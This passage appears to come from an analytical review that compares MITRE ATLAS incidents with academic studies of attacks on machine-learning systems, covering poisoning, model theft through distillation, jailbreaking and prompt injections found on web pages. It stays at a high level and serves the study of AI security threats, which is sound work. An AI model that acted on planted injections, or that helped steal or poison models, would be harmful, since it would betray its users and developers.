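The ATLAS incidents since 2023 support much of the argument. None of the 11 has a step for crafted adversarial data, and several began with failures that a robust model would not have prevented. Raff and colleagues also argue, sensibly, that malware authors have little need to work out how a model makes its decisions, because they can get past antivirus software with "packing" tools that disguise a program's contents.

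The study is less convincing on poisoning, which it calls unrealistic for attackers without full access to the system. Its selection rules excluded the cases most likely to suggest otherwise. Tay was excluded because people attacked it by hand, and VirusTotal presumably because its record cites no references. But an attack can be realistic without using machine learning. Still, ATLAS has since added no incident in which an attacker poisoned training data, so such attacks may indeed be rare.

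Their view of model theft has held up less well. They asked why anyone would steal a model when building one might be easier and the copy could never be better than the original. If Anthropic's account is right, three companies that could build their own models still collected millions of Claude's answers. A copy can save its maker time and money even if it doesn't match the original.

The study also repeats some weaknesses in the records. It treats the $77 million in the Shanghai case as the amount the group took rather than the value of the invoices. It says the translation attack covered only one pair of languages, but the Berkeley team copied Google's Nepali-to-English translation as well as the English-to-German services.

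The authors expect attacks on models, which are now rare, to become more attractive as companies fix easier weaknesses. They advise governments, banks and suppliers of models to prepare first. Many other companies may be slow to follow. In a 2020 survey that the study cites, only six of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Companies without such staff may also be less likely to recognise an attack on a model when it happens.

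### The study of 89 attack scenarios

*Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) used a broader set of cases. Tidjon and Khomh wanted to identify attackers' most common methods and the models and development stages they targeted. They describe their material as 89 "real-world" attack scenarios: the 15 cases then in ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database and 14 from academic papers. One passage gives the last number as 13.

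The number of real attacks they could analyse was much smaller. They found the 60 database entries by searching for the word "attack" in incidents from 2018 to 2022. Only 13 involved methods like those in ATLAS, and removing duplicates left eight. The detailed comparison therefore covers 37 entries:

| Source | Research | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 11 | 4 |
| AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 |
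| Academic papers | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 10 |

Both research entries from the AI Incident Database concern tests of Tesla's Autopilot. The Berkeley translation study appears twice, as an ATLAS case and as an academic paper.

Some of the six other events are hard to regard as attacks on AI. One is the theft of $50 million from the DAO, a cryptocurrency investment fund, through a flaw in its code. Another is a report that a military drone in Libya may have attacked soldiers without human control, which makes the drone the weapon rather than the target.

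In the study's main table, all 27 research entries include the tactic of preparing an attack on a model, but only three of the other ten entries do. Two of those three are doubtful, which leaves only VirusTotal. The doubtful two are an Indian propaganda app and a cloned voice used in a bank fraud, both classified as cases of creating proxy models. In both, the AI produced material to deceive people, and Tidjon and Khomh describe no target model that it imitated.

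This agrees with the finding that attackers in ATLAS rarely craft inputs for a model. But in the July 2026 release of the ATLAS file, the tactic appears in six of the 18 incidents (33%) and 18 of the 50 exercises (36%), so the same test no longer separates the groups. MITRE now uses the tactic for activities such as making deepfakes and LAMEHUG's requests to a language model, and puts writing malicious prompts under Resource Development. A change in how MITRE classifies steps can therefore hide a difference in behaviour.

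The study concludes that convolutional neural networks, which are often used for image recognition, were among the most targeted models. Since researchers carried out most of the attacks, this is better evidence of what researchers liked to test than of what attackers target. Some of the model types are also uncertain. For example, the table lists a specific type of network for the VirusTotal case, but MITRE's record names no model that learned from the altered files.

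### The larger study from 2025

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025), a successor to the earlier study, covers 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from academic papers. The share from papers rose from about 16% in the earlier study to 59%, so the newer study focuses less on attacks that criminals are known to have carried out.

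At least eight of the 26 ATLAS cases that the paper calls "real-world incidents" must be exercises by MITRE's own labels, because even the July 2026 release has only 18 incidents.

The study used an OpenAI language model to extract attackers' methods and targets from more than 300 scientific articles. It identifies gradient-based attacks, automated jailbreaking and several kinds of poisoning as dominant methods, but none of these is common in the ATLAS incidents. The two sources differ because academic papers show what researchers have made work, often before anyone has a reason to use it for a crime.

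Foundjem and colleagues also make a basic mistake in their list of targets by giving GPT-2, a transformer language model, as an example of a convolutional neural network. This is a reason to check the study's automated classifications before relying on its totals, though one error doesn't discredit the whole study.

The study was more useful as a warning about model theft. It listed attacks that copy commercial language models through their public interfaces as a threat missing from ATLAS. ATLAS now covers this threat with the distillation case.

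### What newer incident data add

These figures spread through reviews such as *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, by Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) at Orange, the French telecoms company. It repeats the figure of 89 real-world scenarios and attributes it to ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, without mentioning the academic papers. It also cites a dataset named after ATLAS that contains 500 attacks. ATLAS has never had close to 500 case studies, so the dataset must count something else.

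According to the review, the AI Incident Database had 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026. That is about 20 times the size of ATLAS, but most of its entries need not involve an attacker, because it also includes accidents and other failures, such as a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian.

The attacks are hard to find because the detailed labels, including the attacker's intent, are optional, and Krawczyk and colleagues report that contributors fill them in inconsistently. For the 2022 study, researchers had to read 60 search results by hand to find eight usable cases. Without better labels, someone would have to do the same with the much larger collection before using it to check the ATLAS comparison.

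AVID, a separate database of AI vulnerabilities, is less useful. According to the review, its public site listed 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports, and the project focuses on problems that arise during development.

Individual reports from 2026 support some patterns in the ATLAS incidents and weaken others. The intrusions through the LiteLLM gateway resemble those on Ray servers. But the malicious prompt injections that Google, Forcepoint and Unit 42 found on web pages were not in ATLAS as of July. If MITRE adds them, the difference between incidents and exercises in the use of prompt injection will start to narrow.
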